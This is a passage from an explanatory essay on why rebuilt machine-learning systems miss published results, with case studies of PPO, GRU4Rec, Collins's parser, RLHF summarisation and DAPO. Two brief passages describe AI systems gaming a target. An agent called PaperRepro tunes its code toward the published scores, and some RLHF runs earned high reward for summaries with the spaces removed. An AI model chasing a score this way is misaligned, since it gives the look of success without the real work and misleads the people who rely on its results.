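Li and colleagues used 191 papers for training, 30 to choose which habits to keep, and 40 recent papers for the test. The papers covered recommendation, time series and learning on graphs. For each test paper they compared the rebuild's score with that of the official code:

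gap = |official score − rebuilt score| / larger of the two

If the official code scores 0.80 and the rebuild 0.72, the gap is 0.08/0.80, or 10%. A program that does not run has a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's gap averaged 10.04%, ranging from about 3% for long-term forecasting to 25% for anomaly detection. The best earlier system, AutoReproduce, averaged 34.72% with the same underlying language model.

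PaperRepro can come close to the published scores without finding the details the authors used, because during repairs it compares its results with those scores and keeps changing the code until they are close or it runs out of attempts. Tuning the chemical-name threshold to reach 420 has the same weakness. Removing the repair step raised the average gap from the published scores on recommendation papers from 10.77% to 49.55%, the largest effect of any component. But the step also fixes crashes, so this experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from aiming at the published scores.

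Two other results are more convincing. Without the collection of shared habits, the gap on recommendation papers rose to 36.88%. Those habits came from other papers, so the system could not have found them by adjusting its code to the target's score. Human experts also gave PaperRepro's code an average of 8.49 out of 10 for faithfulness and completeness, compared with 6.23 for AutoReproduce.

These results support the idea that rebuilders often fail because they don't know a field's usual practices. They also make that ignorance a weaker excuse, since related code can supply many of the missing details. Li and colleagues have not yet released their code, so other researchers can't easily check which details PaperRepro recovered.

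### Showing that the missing detail matters

Rebuilders are clearly at fault in some cases. Several third-party versions of GRU4Rec, a recommendation system, contained mistakes that made it look worse than it was. Some of Raff's rebuilds succeeded only after the authors answered his questions.

But the original authors can blame any failed rebuild on some unspecified skill the rebuilder lacked, even when the method doesn't work. If that defence is always accepted, no result can count against the method. To make it testable, the original authors have to name the missing detail, and someone has to add it to the rebuild and see whether the published result returns.

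Goldie and colleagues did well to name the details missing from the rebuild, which were pre-training, longer runs, more computing and newer designs. Google released the model that outsiders needed to test the most important of these. Restoring the details improved the method's scores but did not make it better than simulated annealing on most of the public designs. Google's supporters can still argue that TPU blocks are different, and they may be right, but nobody outside the company can check until Google releases some of those blocks.

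The chemical-name paper's explanation could easily pass this test if split names did cause the shortfall. Suppose the team joins the halves and its count rises from 260 to 410. The missing step then explains 150 of the 160 missing names. If the count rises only to 275, the step explains just 15 of them, and the authors need another explanation for the rest.

The team should make the same change to the dictionary program, which found 210 names before and might find 360 once the split names are rejoined. The original system's lead would then shrink from 210 names to 60, which would mean that most of its published advantage came from joining lines of text.

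## The view that a result resting on unstated details says little about the method

If joining split names accounted for most of the chemical-name finder's lead, the paper's idea of combining two scores would deserve little of the credit. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that if competent people build an idea in several reasonable ways and only some versions reach the published score, something besides the idea is helping to produce it. Authors who answer a failed rebuild by naming a missing detail may therefore justify the published score, but they also weaken their claim about the idea, since it was evidently not enough without that detail.

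### What a theory requires and what a program needs

This view draws on a distinction between a program and a specification that comes from cognitive science, where researchers write programs that simulate human thinking. Addyman and French (2012), in *Computational Modeling in Cognitive Science*, complained that modellers still worked much as they had 25 years earlier, and urged them to make their programs easier for others to use. Cooper and Guest (2014), in *Implementations are not specifications*, agreed that models should be freely available, but warned against confusing a program with a specification. A program may embody a theory, but it usually contains other assumptions too.

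One theory of memory might be that similar items interfere with each other. A program that simulates it also needs a set number of units, starting weights and an order for presenting the items, none of which the theory specifies. If changing one of these changes the program's behaviour, the theory as stated does not explain that behaviour.

Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) give an example in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*. Earlier researchers had built a neural network that names animals and man-made objects, then damaged it in two ways. Cutting connections made everything harder to name, as in one form of dementia. Adding noise to the connections impaired the naming of animals more than that of objects, as in patients with a certain brain infection. The researchers concluded that the two illnesses involve different kinds of damage.

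Guest and colleagues reproduced the published results when they used the same training examples. When they used a closely related set from earlier work on the same model, cutting connections made man-made objects harder to name than animals. The published pattern therefore depended on the examples as well as on the kind of damage. In a second model, which simulates routine tasks such as making coffee, four of the five kinds of damage they tried had equivalent effects, so the theory behind that model could safely leave out the choice among those four.

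Miłkowski, Hensel and Hohol (2018), in *Replicability or reproducibility?*, apply the same reasoning to computers. They think a model has limited scientific value if its results depend on the details of the machine it runs on, with a few exceptions such as models that need a supercomputer.

### Varying the unstated choices

Researchers can test how much a result depends on such details with a multiverse analysis. They keep the stated idea fixed, run the combinations of reasonable options for the unstated choices, and report the whole range of results. Wang and colleagues' 12 versions of the star calculation were a small analysis of this kind. Di Nepi and colleagues compared several readings of Titans but did not publish the range. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends multiverse analysis for AI research and argues that a result is not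 robust if it holds for only some of the combinations.

Suppose the chemical-name team joins the split names for both programs. The dictionary program now returns 400 phrases, including 360 of the 500 names, so its F1 is 0.80. The team then runs the rebuilt system with both formulas and three thresholds (all numbers are invented):

| Formula | Threshold | Names found | Phrases returned | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
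| Product | 0.7 | 330 | 350 | 0.78 |
| Product | 0.6 | 410 | 460 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.5 | 430 | 550 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.7 | 440 | 680 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.6 | 450 | 800 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.5 | 455 | 950 | 0.63 |

The system beats the dictionary program in two of the six versions. This shows that a system combining the two scores can outperform the dictionary program, but it does not support the broader claim that combining them is better than using a dictionary. The result also depends on the measure, since five of the six versions have higher recall than the dictionary program.

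The fraction two out of six depends on which thresholds the team chose to try, so it doesn't mean the idea has a one-in-three chance of working. A competent team would also tune the threshold. With the best threshold for each formula, the product scores 0.85 and the average scores 0.75, so the result depends mainly on the formula.

The options also have to be reasonable, because almost any method fails with bad enough settings. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) found in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* that programs learned little or nothing when every choice was made at random. They therefore varied a few related choices together, such as the learning rate and batch size, and kept the rest at values known to work.

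Some published results have held up better than others under this test. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) repeated an experiment on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights, and found that claims about which was better depended heavily on the learning rate. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalysed a social-science study that used AI to classify political texts. The effects mostly kept the same direction, but some versions could not be analysed because the language model left too many texts unclassified.

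### The case of PPO

The best-known example in AI concerns two reinforcement-learning algorithms, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) and its successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017). Both train a policy, a network that gives each possible action a probability. If one update changes the policy too much, the experience collected with the old policy is no longer a good guide to the new one. TRPO limits the average change in the action probabilities directly, which takes a lot of computing. PPO uses a cheaper method called clipping. For each action, it calculates the ratio

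ρ = new probability / old probability

and adjusts the policy to increase the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

A is how much better the action turned out than expected, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, once a good action has become 20% more likely, the program gains nothing by making it even more likely.

PPO scored higher than TRPO, and many researchers gave clipping the credit. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked at the standard PPO program and found nine additions that the PPO paper described barely or not at all. The program rescaled the rewards and the inputs, for example, and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. TRPO could use most of these additions too, so Engstrom and colleagues tested each algorithm with and without them. They trained at least 80 agents for each score,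 on three tasks in which simulated bodies learn to move:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| Share of PPO's lead due to the additions | 52–111% | 79–90% | 60–202% |

The last row follows from the scores above it. On Hopper, standard PPO leads plain TRPO by 470 points. Giving TRPO the additions first gains 423 points, and then switching to PPO gains the other 47. In the opposite order, the switch gains 99 points and the additions gain 371. The additions account for 79% to 90% of the lead, depending on the order. A share above 100% means switching from TRPO to PPO lowered the score.

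The additions thus explain at least half of PPO's lead on every task. Engstrom and colleagues go further and write that, with the additions held fixed, the choice of algorithm did not seem to matter significantly. Judging by their own margins of error, it did matter on Humanoid, where PPO was clearly better than TRPO without the additions and clearly worse with them. TRPO's score of 1,030 with the additions may also be too favorable, because they searched for the best set of additions for TRPO but kept the standard set for PPO.

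They also removed clipping from PPO and searched for the additions that worked best with what remained. This version did about as well as standard PPO on Humanoid, slightly worse on Hopper and 13% worse on Walker2d. Good scores did not require clipping, but the Walker2d result suggests that it may have helped.

Someone who rebuilt PPO without the additions would have scored 2,735 on Walker2d, 17% below the standard program and slightly below plain TRPO. They could correctly have reported that clipping alone showed no advantage over TRPO on that task, but not that the PPO program did not work.

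Later studies found that clipping mattered more in some settings than in others. Andrychowicz and colleagues built more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated tasks. To check the program, they set every choice as in the standard PPO implementation and got scores similar to the published ones. PPO's clipped formula did best on four tasks and was among the best on the fifth, although the comparison did not include TRPO.

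Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that not every detail improved performance. Starting the policy's last layer with smaller weights, a choice papers rarely mention, raised the Humanoid score by 66%. But one of the nine additions, a second kind of clipping applied to the program's predictions of future reward, made performance worse.

Different PPO programs still produce different results. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five popular PPO programs with matching settings on 56 Atari games. Three beat a professional human tester in half of their trials, and the other two in less than 15%. They also repeated a study of the best settings for another algorithm with a different program for that algorithm, and two of the study's three conclusions changed.

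*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of removing clipping from GRPO, a method for training language models that is derived from PPO. Without clipping, average scores on English maths tests rose slightly for all three models, but one model's average on Chinese tests fell from 30.1 to 26.6. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that leading companies train.

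### Results that depend on the random seed

A random seed is the clearest example of a detail that should not matter, because no theory of image recognition depends on its value. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) trained ten kinds of image-recognition network on six datasets, ten times each with different seeds. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ranking of the networks varied greatly from one run to the next. Rerunning the comparison with the same seed would give the same winner each time, even though a different network would often win with another seed.

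The networks were nearly tied on MNIST, however, with most of them misreading fewer than 1% of the digits. An unstable ranking among such close results undermines the claim that one network is better than another, but all of them can still read digits. The rankings were more stable on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset of photographs. Bouthillier and colleagues also looked at a published claim that a revised version of a network called ResNet beats the original. The revised version tended to do better across the datasets, but by less than its inventors had reported. The inventors' study used much deeper networks, so the two results are not directly comparable.

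A conclusion can depend on the choice of model in the same way. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) examined surprising reports that language models improve even with noisy training rewards or very little training. These effects appeared mainly on tasks the models were already good at. Repeating such an experiment with the same model and task would support the finding without revealing that limit.

### When the details are the achievement

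Engineers can accept this evidence and still reject the conclusion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the PPO studies and concludes that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". On this reading, PPO is the whole program, and clipping is only its best-known part. The program's scores were real, and people who copied it could reproduce them.

A system that works only within a narrow range of settings still works. Certain wires in the TEA laser had to be short, and its beam burned things whether or not the builders knew why the length mattered. A company that needs to find chemical names can use the version with a threshold of 0.6 and ignore the other five. Finding settings that work may have been the hardest part of the project.

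A method can also be useful even if its inventors are wrong about why it works. Batch normalization, introduced in 2015, rescales the values inside a network during training. According to Bouthillier and colleagues, later work confirmed that it improves large networks but discredited the original explanation. By then, researchers had successfully built on it for years.

This example only partly supports the engineers. Batch normalization became trusted because it worked in many networks built by different people, and a result from one narrow combination lacks that kind of evidence. Without knowing why a threshold of 0.6 works on patents, researchers can't predict whether it will work on journal articles.

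### Claims about ideas and claims about systems

Much of this dispute depends on what the original authors claimed. Guest and colleagues distinguish a proof of concept, which shows that a set of assumptions could produce some behaviour, from the stronger claim that the assumptions imply it. One working program is enough for a proof of concept, but the stronger claim requires evidence that the behaviour occurs no matter how one fills in the details the assumptions leave open.

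The same distinction applies to AI systems. "Our program found 420 of the 500 names" is a claim about a system, and the best way to check it is to rerun that program. A failed rebuild that made different choices is weak evidence against it. "Combining spelling and context finds names better than a dictionary" is a claim about an idea. A failed rebuild can count against that claim even if it differs from the original, as long as its choices were reasonable and it passed its positive controls.

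If the chemical-name team answers the six versions by saying that it always meant the product with a threshold of 0.6, it can defend its system but not the general claim about combining scores. It might still have a narrower idea worth testing, which is that requiring a phrase to do well on both scores helps. For example, a phrase with a spelling score of 1.0 and a context score of 0.45 has an average of 0.725, which passes all three thresholds, but a product of 0.45, which passes none. The team could test this idea without the product by setting a separate minimum for each score and checking whether the system still beats the dictionary program.

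## How far unstated details move the results

If unstated details usually moved a score by a tenth of a point, the four views would differ little, because a rebuild that fell well short would point to a bug or a false result. If they usually halved the score, a failed rebuild would mean almost nothing until the original authors had helped. A few researchers have tried to measure the effect. Ideally, they report the original score, the score of a rebuild from the text alone, the details recovered afterward, and the score with those details restored. Only the oldest of the cases below includes all four.

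### Thirty missing details in a parser

In his 1999 doctoral thesis, Michael Collins described a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. It learned from newspaper sentences whose structure people had marked by hand. Neural networks have since overtaken parsers of this kind, but work on this one still provides one of the clearest measurements of how missing details affect results.

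Bikel (2004), in *Intricacies of Collins’ Parsing Model*, wanted the parser as a baseline for his own research. He programmed everything in the thesis and fell short of its performance. He found the missing details by analysing the output of Collins's program, reading the code and talking to Collins at length. On sentences of up to 40 words, the F1 scores were:

- Collins's own parser: 89.97
- rebuild from the published descriptions: 88.91
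- rebuild with the unpublished details: 90.01

The unpublished details raised the score by about one point. The original parser was only 10 points from a perfect score, so the rebuild from the text had about 11% more error. Collins had also tested the parser without some features that the thesis does describe. Error rose by 9.9% without the feature that records whether a verb has already appeared on the same side of a phrase's main word, and by 7.6% without the one that tracks the phrases a word still needs to complete it. He tested on sentences of all lengths, so the comparison is rough, but the unpublished details together mattered about as much as a main feature of the method.

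Bikel counted more than 30 of them and tested several separately:

| Change to the complete rebuild | F1 |
|---|---|
| No change | 90.01 |
| Treat rare words as the thesis describes | 90.08 |
| Use the thesis's beam width of 100,000 instead of the program's 10,000 | 90.02 |
| Train on 120 sentences that the program skips | 89.98 |
| Correct probabilities that do not add up to 1 | 89.87 |
| Drop a rule about where phrases with commas can end | 89.66 |
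| Count words separately on each side of a phrase's main word | 89.28 |
| Leave out all the unpublished details | 88.91 |

Most of these changes made almost no difference, and one slightly improved the parser. The beam width, which sets how far an analysis can fall behind the current best before the parser drops it, differs by a factor of ten between the thesis and the program. A rebuilder who followed the thesis would have got almost the same score, but parsing would have taken 3.4 times as long.

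Keeping separate counts for words to the left and right of a phrase's main word lowered the score by 0.73 points, two thirds of the total loss. The thesis implies separate counts, but Collins had pooled them. The parser uses these counts to estimate how common a word is for its part of speech when the training data has too few examples of the word in its full context. A reader could not have guessed that this choice mattered far more than the beam width. Bikel warns that the details probably interact, and he claims only that they matter together.

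An incomplete rebuild of the same parser still led to a correct finding, that statistics on word pairs add little to its accuracy. In 2001 Daniel Gildea rebuilt a simpler version, and the missing details left it with 16.7% more error than Collins had reported. He used it to test a popular explanation of the parser's success, that it learned which pairs of words tend to go together. When he removed the word-pair statistics, F1 fell by only 0.45 points. Bikel repeated the test on his complete rebuild, and F1 fell by 0.29 points.

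### A shortfall of 20 points that nobody explained

Marieke van Erp and Lourens van der Meij rebuilt a system for named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. *Offspring from Reproduction Problems* (2013), by Antske Fokkens and colleagues, reports that the rebuilt system's F-score stayed 20 points below the published one, even after feedback from an author of the original system. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues quote this result in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021).

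The shortfall is almost 20 times as large as Bikel's, but it is weaker evidence about unstated details because a missing detail is only one possible cause. Bikel knew what had caused his shortfall because he had closed it.

Belz and colleagues cite Fokkens's paper and two others for the more general finding that NLP results can depend heavily on small settings, such as how rare a word must be before a program treats it as unknown, how the program handles ties, and whether it ignores capital letters. Rebuilders often discover this only when a missing setting forces them to try several values. Belz and colleagues worry that such sensitive results will not carry over to new data.

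### Six versions of GRU4Rec

GRU4Rec is a recommendation system that predicts which item a website visitor will look at next. Its inventors introduced it in 2015 and published an improved version in 2017. Many researchers have used it as a baseline, so a poor rebuild can make newer systems look better than they are. In *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) compared six public rebuilds with the official program. Hidasi co-invented GRU4Rec and so has a stake in the official version, but the two released their test code.

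Unlike in the parser case, the official code was public throughout, and the papers describe the main features. The rebuilders therefore lost accuracy mostly through their own omissions and mistakes, and much less through gaps in the papers.

Hidasi and Czapp separated the effects of missing features and bugs. They switched off the features of the official program that each rebuild lacked, which showed how well a correct program with the same features could do. Then they repaired many of the bugs in the rebuild. They measured recall at 20, the share of cases in which the item the visitor actually viewed next was among the program's top 20 suggestions. On Yoochoose, a dataset from an online shop, the full official program scored 0.680 with one of its two main training formulas. The other scores with that formula were:

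| Rebuild | Official program with the same features | Rebuild as released | Rebuild after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4REC-pytorch | 0.458 | 0.117 | 0.427 |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | 0.456 | 0.386 | 0.461 |
| KerasGRU4Rec | 0.672 | 0.639 | 0.677 |
| Recpack | 0.671 | 0.621 | 0.638 |
| Torch-GRU4Rec | 0.669 | 0.667 | not repaired |

("As released" includes small fixes that the programs needed in order to run.)

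The sixth rebuild, from a Microsoft collection, is missing because it was a different algorithm under the same name. It was so slow at ranking that its own example ranked only 50 items.

GRU4REC-pytorch lost 0.563 in recall. Missing features account for 0.222 of that, and the repairs recovered 0.310. Its worst bugs were in the training formulas. For example, it converted its scores into probabilities twice, so it had only very weak signals to learn from.

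The missing feature that reduced accuracy most was probably a form of sampling. During training, GRU4Rec learns to score the item a visitor chose above other items. Comparing it with every item in the shop is slow, so the program compares it with a sample of items from other visitors' sessions, plus extra items chosen at random. The two rebuilds limited to about 0.46 both lack the extra random items. KerasGRU4Rec scores every item instead of sampling, which preserved its accuracy but made training 336 times slower on the largest dataset.

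A single number in GRU4Rec_Tensorflow caused one of the biggest losses. Its optimizer sets the size of each adjustment from a running total, and that total started too high. On Diginetica, a smaller shopping dataset, repairs raised the program's recall from 0.028 to 0.301. Hidasi and Czapp made two other minor changes at the same time but blame the starting value for the poor training.

The same omission can also affect results much more on one dataset than on another. Torch-GRU4Rec, the most faithful rebuild, had 2% lower recall than the official program on Yoochoose but 23% lower recall on RetailRocket, another set of shopping sessions. A team that tested it only on Yoochoose would have concluded that its missing features hardly mattered.

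The comparison probably favours the official program somewhat. Hidasi and Czapp tuned the hyperparameters on the full official version, then applied those settings to each rebuild where it supported them. Tuning each rebuild separately might have reduced some of the losses, but it could not have fixed the bugs.

### Training a model to summarise

In 2020 OpenAI published an influential experiment in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences guide the training of a language model. The task was to summarise posts from the website Reddit. The model first learned to imitate summaries that people had written. A second network, the reward model, learned from pairs of summaries to predict which one a person would prefer. OpenAI then used PPO to train the first model to earn a high reward:

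R = r − β · KL

Here r is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, which was trained to imitate human summaries, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt this process and listed 25 details they considered relevant. They consulted OpenAI's code, so they did not rebuild it from the text alone. They reproduced the main finding that larger models write better summaries. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from their best model, which has 6.9 billion weights, beat human ones nearly 80% of the time.

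The rebuilt models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights beat the 1.3-billion-weight model that OpenAI had released. They were larger and came from a different family, so the result supports the published pattern but does not reproduce a published number.

Some of the details concern a common programming habit that can cause errors. Programs pad short texts to a common length with a filler token, and many programmers use the end-of-text token for this. Training ignores filler, so it also ignores the token that marks the real end of the text. The model therefore never learns to stop and often keeps writing past the end of its summary. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by using a separate filler token.

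They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. PPO's ratio of new to old probability should be exactly 1 before the first update, but with dropout on, the same network gives two different probabilities, so the ratio is not 1.

Huang and colleagues had to guess other details. OpenAI trained on a million summaries, but the dataset has only 116,722 posts. They made what they call an educated guess that OpenAI had gone through the posts about 8.6 times, in a new order each time.

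Huang and colleagues also report a mistake in OpenAI's paper that may only be a difference in notation. According to the paper, the starting weights in the last layer of the reward model follow the distribution N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the number of values that represent each token. Huang and colleagues give N(0, 1/√(d + 1)), based on the code, and call the paper's version a typo. The second number in this notation can mean either the standard deviation or its square, the variance. If OpenAI's researchers meant the variance in the paper and used the standard deviation in the code, the two agree exactly. With d = 1,023, a rebuilder who mistook that variance for a standard deviation would start with weights 32 times too small.

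Huang and colleagues did not score a version without the 25 details, so their work can't show the details' combined effect. Of the PPO details, they tested only reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Adding filler on the left of a text instead of the right changed the largest reward model's average score by only about 0.0005.

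Chance had a much larger effect. The team trained its models with four random seeds, and two runs of the smallest model earned high rewards for summaries that ran words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 picked these over human summaries less than 20% of the time. An outsider who trained the model once and got one of these runs might have spent weeks looking for a missing detail.

### A reasoning recipe with parts left out

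In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it used reinforcement learning to train R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek also applied the method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from another company, and reported a score of 47% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. Current models score far higher.

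Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, started from the same Qwen model and trained it with GRPO, the PPO-based method that DeepSeek had used. They reached only 30%. They suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical training details, and they cite seven other papers whose writers had met similar difficulties. They then added techniques one after another:

| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
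| DeepSeek's published result | 47 |
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Also ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Also raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Also penalise answers that come close to the length limit | 41 |
| Also give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Also replace problems that are too easy or too hard | 50 |

The last addition brought the largest gain, and the formula for GRPO shows why it might help. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this experiment, and the program gives each a reward r of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It then computes

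A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and makes answers with a positive A more likely. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. As the model improves, more problems become useless in this way. Yu and colleagues replaced them with problems on which the model got some answers right and some wrong.

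Yu and colleagues also raised PPO's upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, leaving the lower limit at 0.2, because the model's answers were growing too similar. With an upper limit of 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to only about 0.012 in one update, while a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Unlikely tokens therefore had little chance to become common.

The researchers devised these techniques themselves and did not find out what DeepSeek had done, so the 50% is not the score of a restored original. It is higher than DeepSeek's result and took half as many training steps. They also collected their own 17,000 training problems. The 17-point shortfall could have come from a difference in the data, in ordinary settings, or in something else that none of the five techniques addresses.

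The gain from each technique also depends on the order in which the techniques were added, as with the additions to PPO. Replacing problems added eight points to a system that already had the other four techniques, and might have added more or less to plain GRPO. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the one-point gain from equal token weights is less than a third of a problem. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at the test, which reduces the effect of chance in answering, but they don't report how much scores vary across repeated training runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The total gain of 20 points is much too large to dismiss, and it shows that choices a short description could easily omit can change the score by more than the gap between the rebuild and DeepSeek's result.

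### How ordinary reproductions turn out

Belz and colleagues offer a broader comparison. They collected 549 scores that later teams had tried to reproduce under the same conditions, from 34 pairs of original and follow-up papers in NLP. In 36 cases the later team got no score, for example because the code did not work. Of the other 513, 77 matched exactly, or 15%. (Belz and colleagues give 14.03%, which is the share of all 549.)

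Most of the exact matches came from reruns, and 60 of the 77 came from the study by Wieling's team. The remaining studies included both reruns and rebuilds. About 17 of their 419 scores, or 4%, matched exactly.

An exact match is a strict test, however. Among the scores that differed, about two fifths were within 1% of the original and three quarters were within 5%. Including the exact matches, roughly half of the reproduced scores were within 1% and four fifths were within 5%. By this measure, Bikel's rebuild from the thesis, 1.2% below the original, was unremarkable. Plain GRPO, 36% below DeepSeek's score, and the worst GRU4Rec rebuild in the table above, 83% below the official program, were extreme cases.

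Of the 436 scores that differed, 258 (59%) were worse than the original and 178 were better. Belz and colleagues say the reason is unclear, but one study accounts for most of the imbalance. A 2020 reproduction of a system that labels words with their grammatical roles contributed 87 scores, of which 78 were worse. Without it, 180 scores were worse and 169 were better. The 59% is therefore poor evidence that reproductions generally score lower, whether because original authors tend to publish their luckier results or because later teams tend to miss something useful.

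The scores also depend on who reproduces the system. Four teams reproduced the same essay-grading system and compared the same 46 scores with the originals. The teams got better scores than the original in 26, 24, 17 and 8 cases. According to Belz and colleagues, all four found similarly large deviations, but only the team with 8 called its reproduction unsuccessful.

Small differences in scores don't necessarily change how systems compare. João Rodrigues and colleagues recreated six systems from a 2018 competition in which programs had to choose the assumption that completes an argument. Each system's accuracy was within 0.04 of the original, and the ranking was the same. The original data had accidentally contained clues to the answers, and when the team tested the systems on a corrected version, the scores fell sharply. Closely matching the published results had therefore not shown that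 the systems could reason about arguments.

### Why the best-known cases overstate the effect

Researchers seldom write about a missing detail that made no difference. If a rebuild reaches the expected score on the first try, its builders have no reason to look for gaps in the description and little to publish about them. If it falls far short, they may search for months, and finding the cause gives them a paper. Benureau and Rougier point out that failures nobody can explain often go unreported too. The published cases are therefore mostly those in which the effect was large and someone explained it.

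A hypothetical example shows how much selective reporting can exaggerate the effect of unstated details. Suppose that of 100 gaps in published descriptions, 80 have no effect on a rebuilt system's score, 15 lower it by 1 point and 5 lower it by 10 points. The average loss is 0.65 points. Now suppose that researchers publish reports on 1% of the harmless gaps, 20% of the 1-point gaps and 80% of the 10-point gaps. The expected number of published cases is then 0.8 harmless, 3 small and 4 large, with an average loss of about 5.5 points. Someone who read only those cases would overestimate the average effect more than eightfold.

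Researchers who check every detail do find harmless gaps. Bikel's table has several, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found others in the recommendation code released by the social network X. Thirty-six references were to parameters in old code that the current system never runs. Anyone searching only for missing values would have counted these as gaps, but filling them could not change what users see. Bekavac and Mayer also identified 13 places where the working system does depend on something missing from the release, such as a model or a list of labels. The effect of these 13 gaps is unknown, because outsiders cannot restore the missing parts and compare the results.

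The survey by Belz and colleagues is less affected by this selection, because some of its studies chose papers at random and others were part of an organised exercise with common rules. But most of the papers entered the survey because their titles mentioned reproduction or replication, and it leaves out the many rebuilds that researchers make only as baselines for their own systems. It also dates from 2021, so it contains little about training large language models, where a single run can cost too much to repeat.

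Even a typical deviation can matter if the claimed advantage is small. Titans' published lead over iTransformer in forecasting was about 7%, so a 5% change in one of the scores would remove most of it. The same change would hardly affect a claim that one system finds twice as many names as another.

The chemical-name rebuild found 260 names instead of 420, a 38% drop that is far outside the usual range. An unstated setting could still be the cause, but the team should first rule out the kinds of fault that Hidasi and Czapp found behind losses of that size: errors in the formulas, missing components and training that never worked properly. The team can check for all of these without help from the original authors.

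## Whether rebuilders' interpretations can be trusted

Even if the chemical-name team checks its formulas, components and training and finds no errors, its interpretations could explain the low count. To judge them, a reader needs to know whether the team noticed each gap in the papers, whether it filled the gap as the original authors had, and whether it disclosed its choice. A team can do well on one of these and badly on another. This team noticed that the threshold was missing and logged its choice of 0.6, but 0.6 may be wrong. It did not notice that it had to rejoin names split across two lines, so its log has no entry for that step and readers can't question it.

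Even a well-reasoned choice can be wrong. Anyone rebuilding Collins's parser from his thesis had good reason to count words separately on each side of a phrase's main word, but doing so would have lowered the parser's score by 0.73 points.

Most of the evidence on how well rebuilders interpret papers comes from AI agents, language models that write and run programs with little supervision. Researchers can give an agent hundreds of descriptions whose gaps they already know, more than most human volunteers would have time for.

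### Noticing the gap

Ma and colleagues tested whether language models notice gaps. They assembled 660 short descriptions of methods, each with one gap. In 163 of them, the gap was a real one that someone had found while implementing a published method and described on GitHub or in a reproducibility report. There was also evidence of the right answer for each of these. The researchers made the other 497 by altering one detail in a complete description.

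GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 13 models they tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced it in July as the company's flagship, though OpenAI has released newer models since. Two machine-learning researchers also tried the tasks on a smaller sample, with a third settling their disagreements. On the real gaps, the scores out of 100 were:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
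| Tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones | 67.5 | 91 |
| Find the gap and label it correctly | 9.6 | 52 |
| Ask for the missing information, once told the gap | 80.6 | 90 |

Sol accepted 31% of the incomplete descriptions as complete and rejected 34% of the complete ones, so its approval is weak evidence that a description is complete.

The score of 9.6 understates how well Sol finds gaps. To get credit, a model had to describe the gap, say whether it was an omission, an ambiguity or a contradiction, and put it in one of ten finer categories. Sol found the gap in 16.0% of cases if its labels are not counted. When Ma and colleagues stopped asking for labels, the figure rose to 40.5%. Rebuilders don't need the labels, so 40.5% is the better guide to how useful the model would be to them, though it would still miss about three gaps in five.

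Some of Sol's misses were sensible questions about a different gap. One description was of a network that divides an image into an "8 × 8 cell grid" to find key points. Sol asked whether this meant cells of 8 by 8 pixels or a grid of 8 by 8 cells. The recorded gap was a missing final layer that produces 65 numbers for each cell, so Sol's answer counted as wrong, although a rebuilder might want to know both things. With five guesses, Sol did only a little better, including the recorded gap in 23.3% of cases.

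The experts missed about half of the real gaps under the full scoring, even though they knew that each description had one. But they had only the text. Someone writing the program would soon discover the missing final layer, because the network could not produce its output without it. They would probably still miss an omitted operation that changes the numbers but not their layout, because the program runs without it.

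Sol was much better at asking about a known gap than at finding one. When Ma and colleagues told it what the gap was, 80.6% of its questions would have settled the matter if answered, compared with 13.6% when it had to find the gap first. Its most common fault was asking for too little. In one case it asked which of two inputs should receive some extra variables, but not whether one of those inputs also required a change to another setting. A model can therefore help a rebuilder write to the authors about a gap she has found, but she shouldn't rely on it to find the gaps.

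### Choosing what the authors chose

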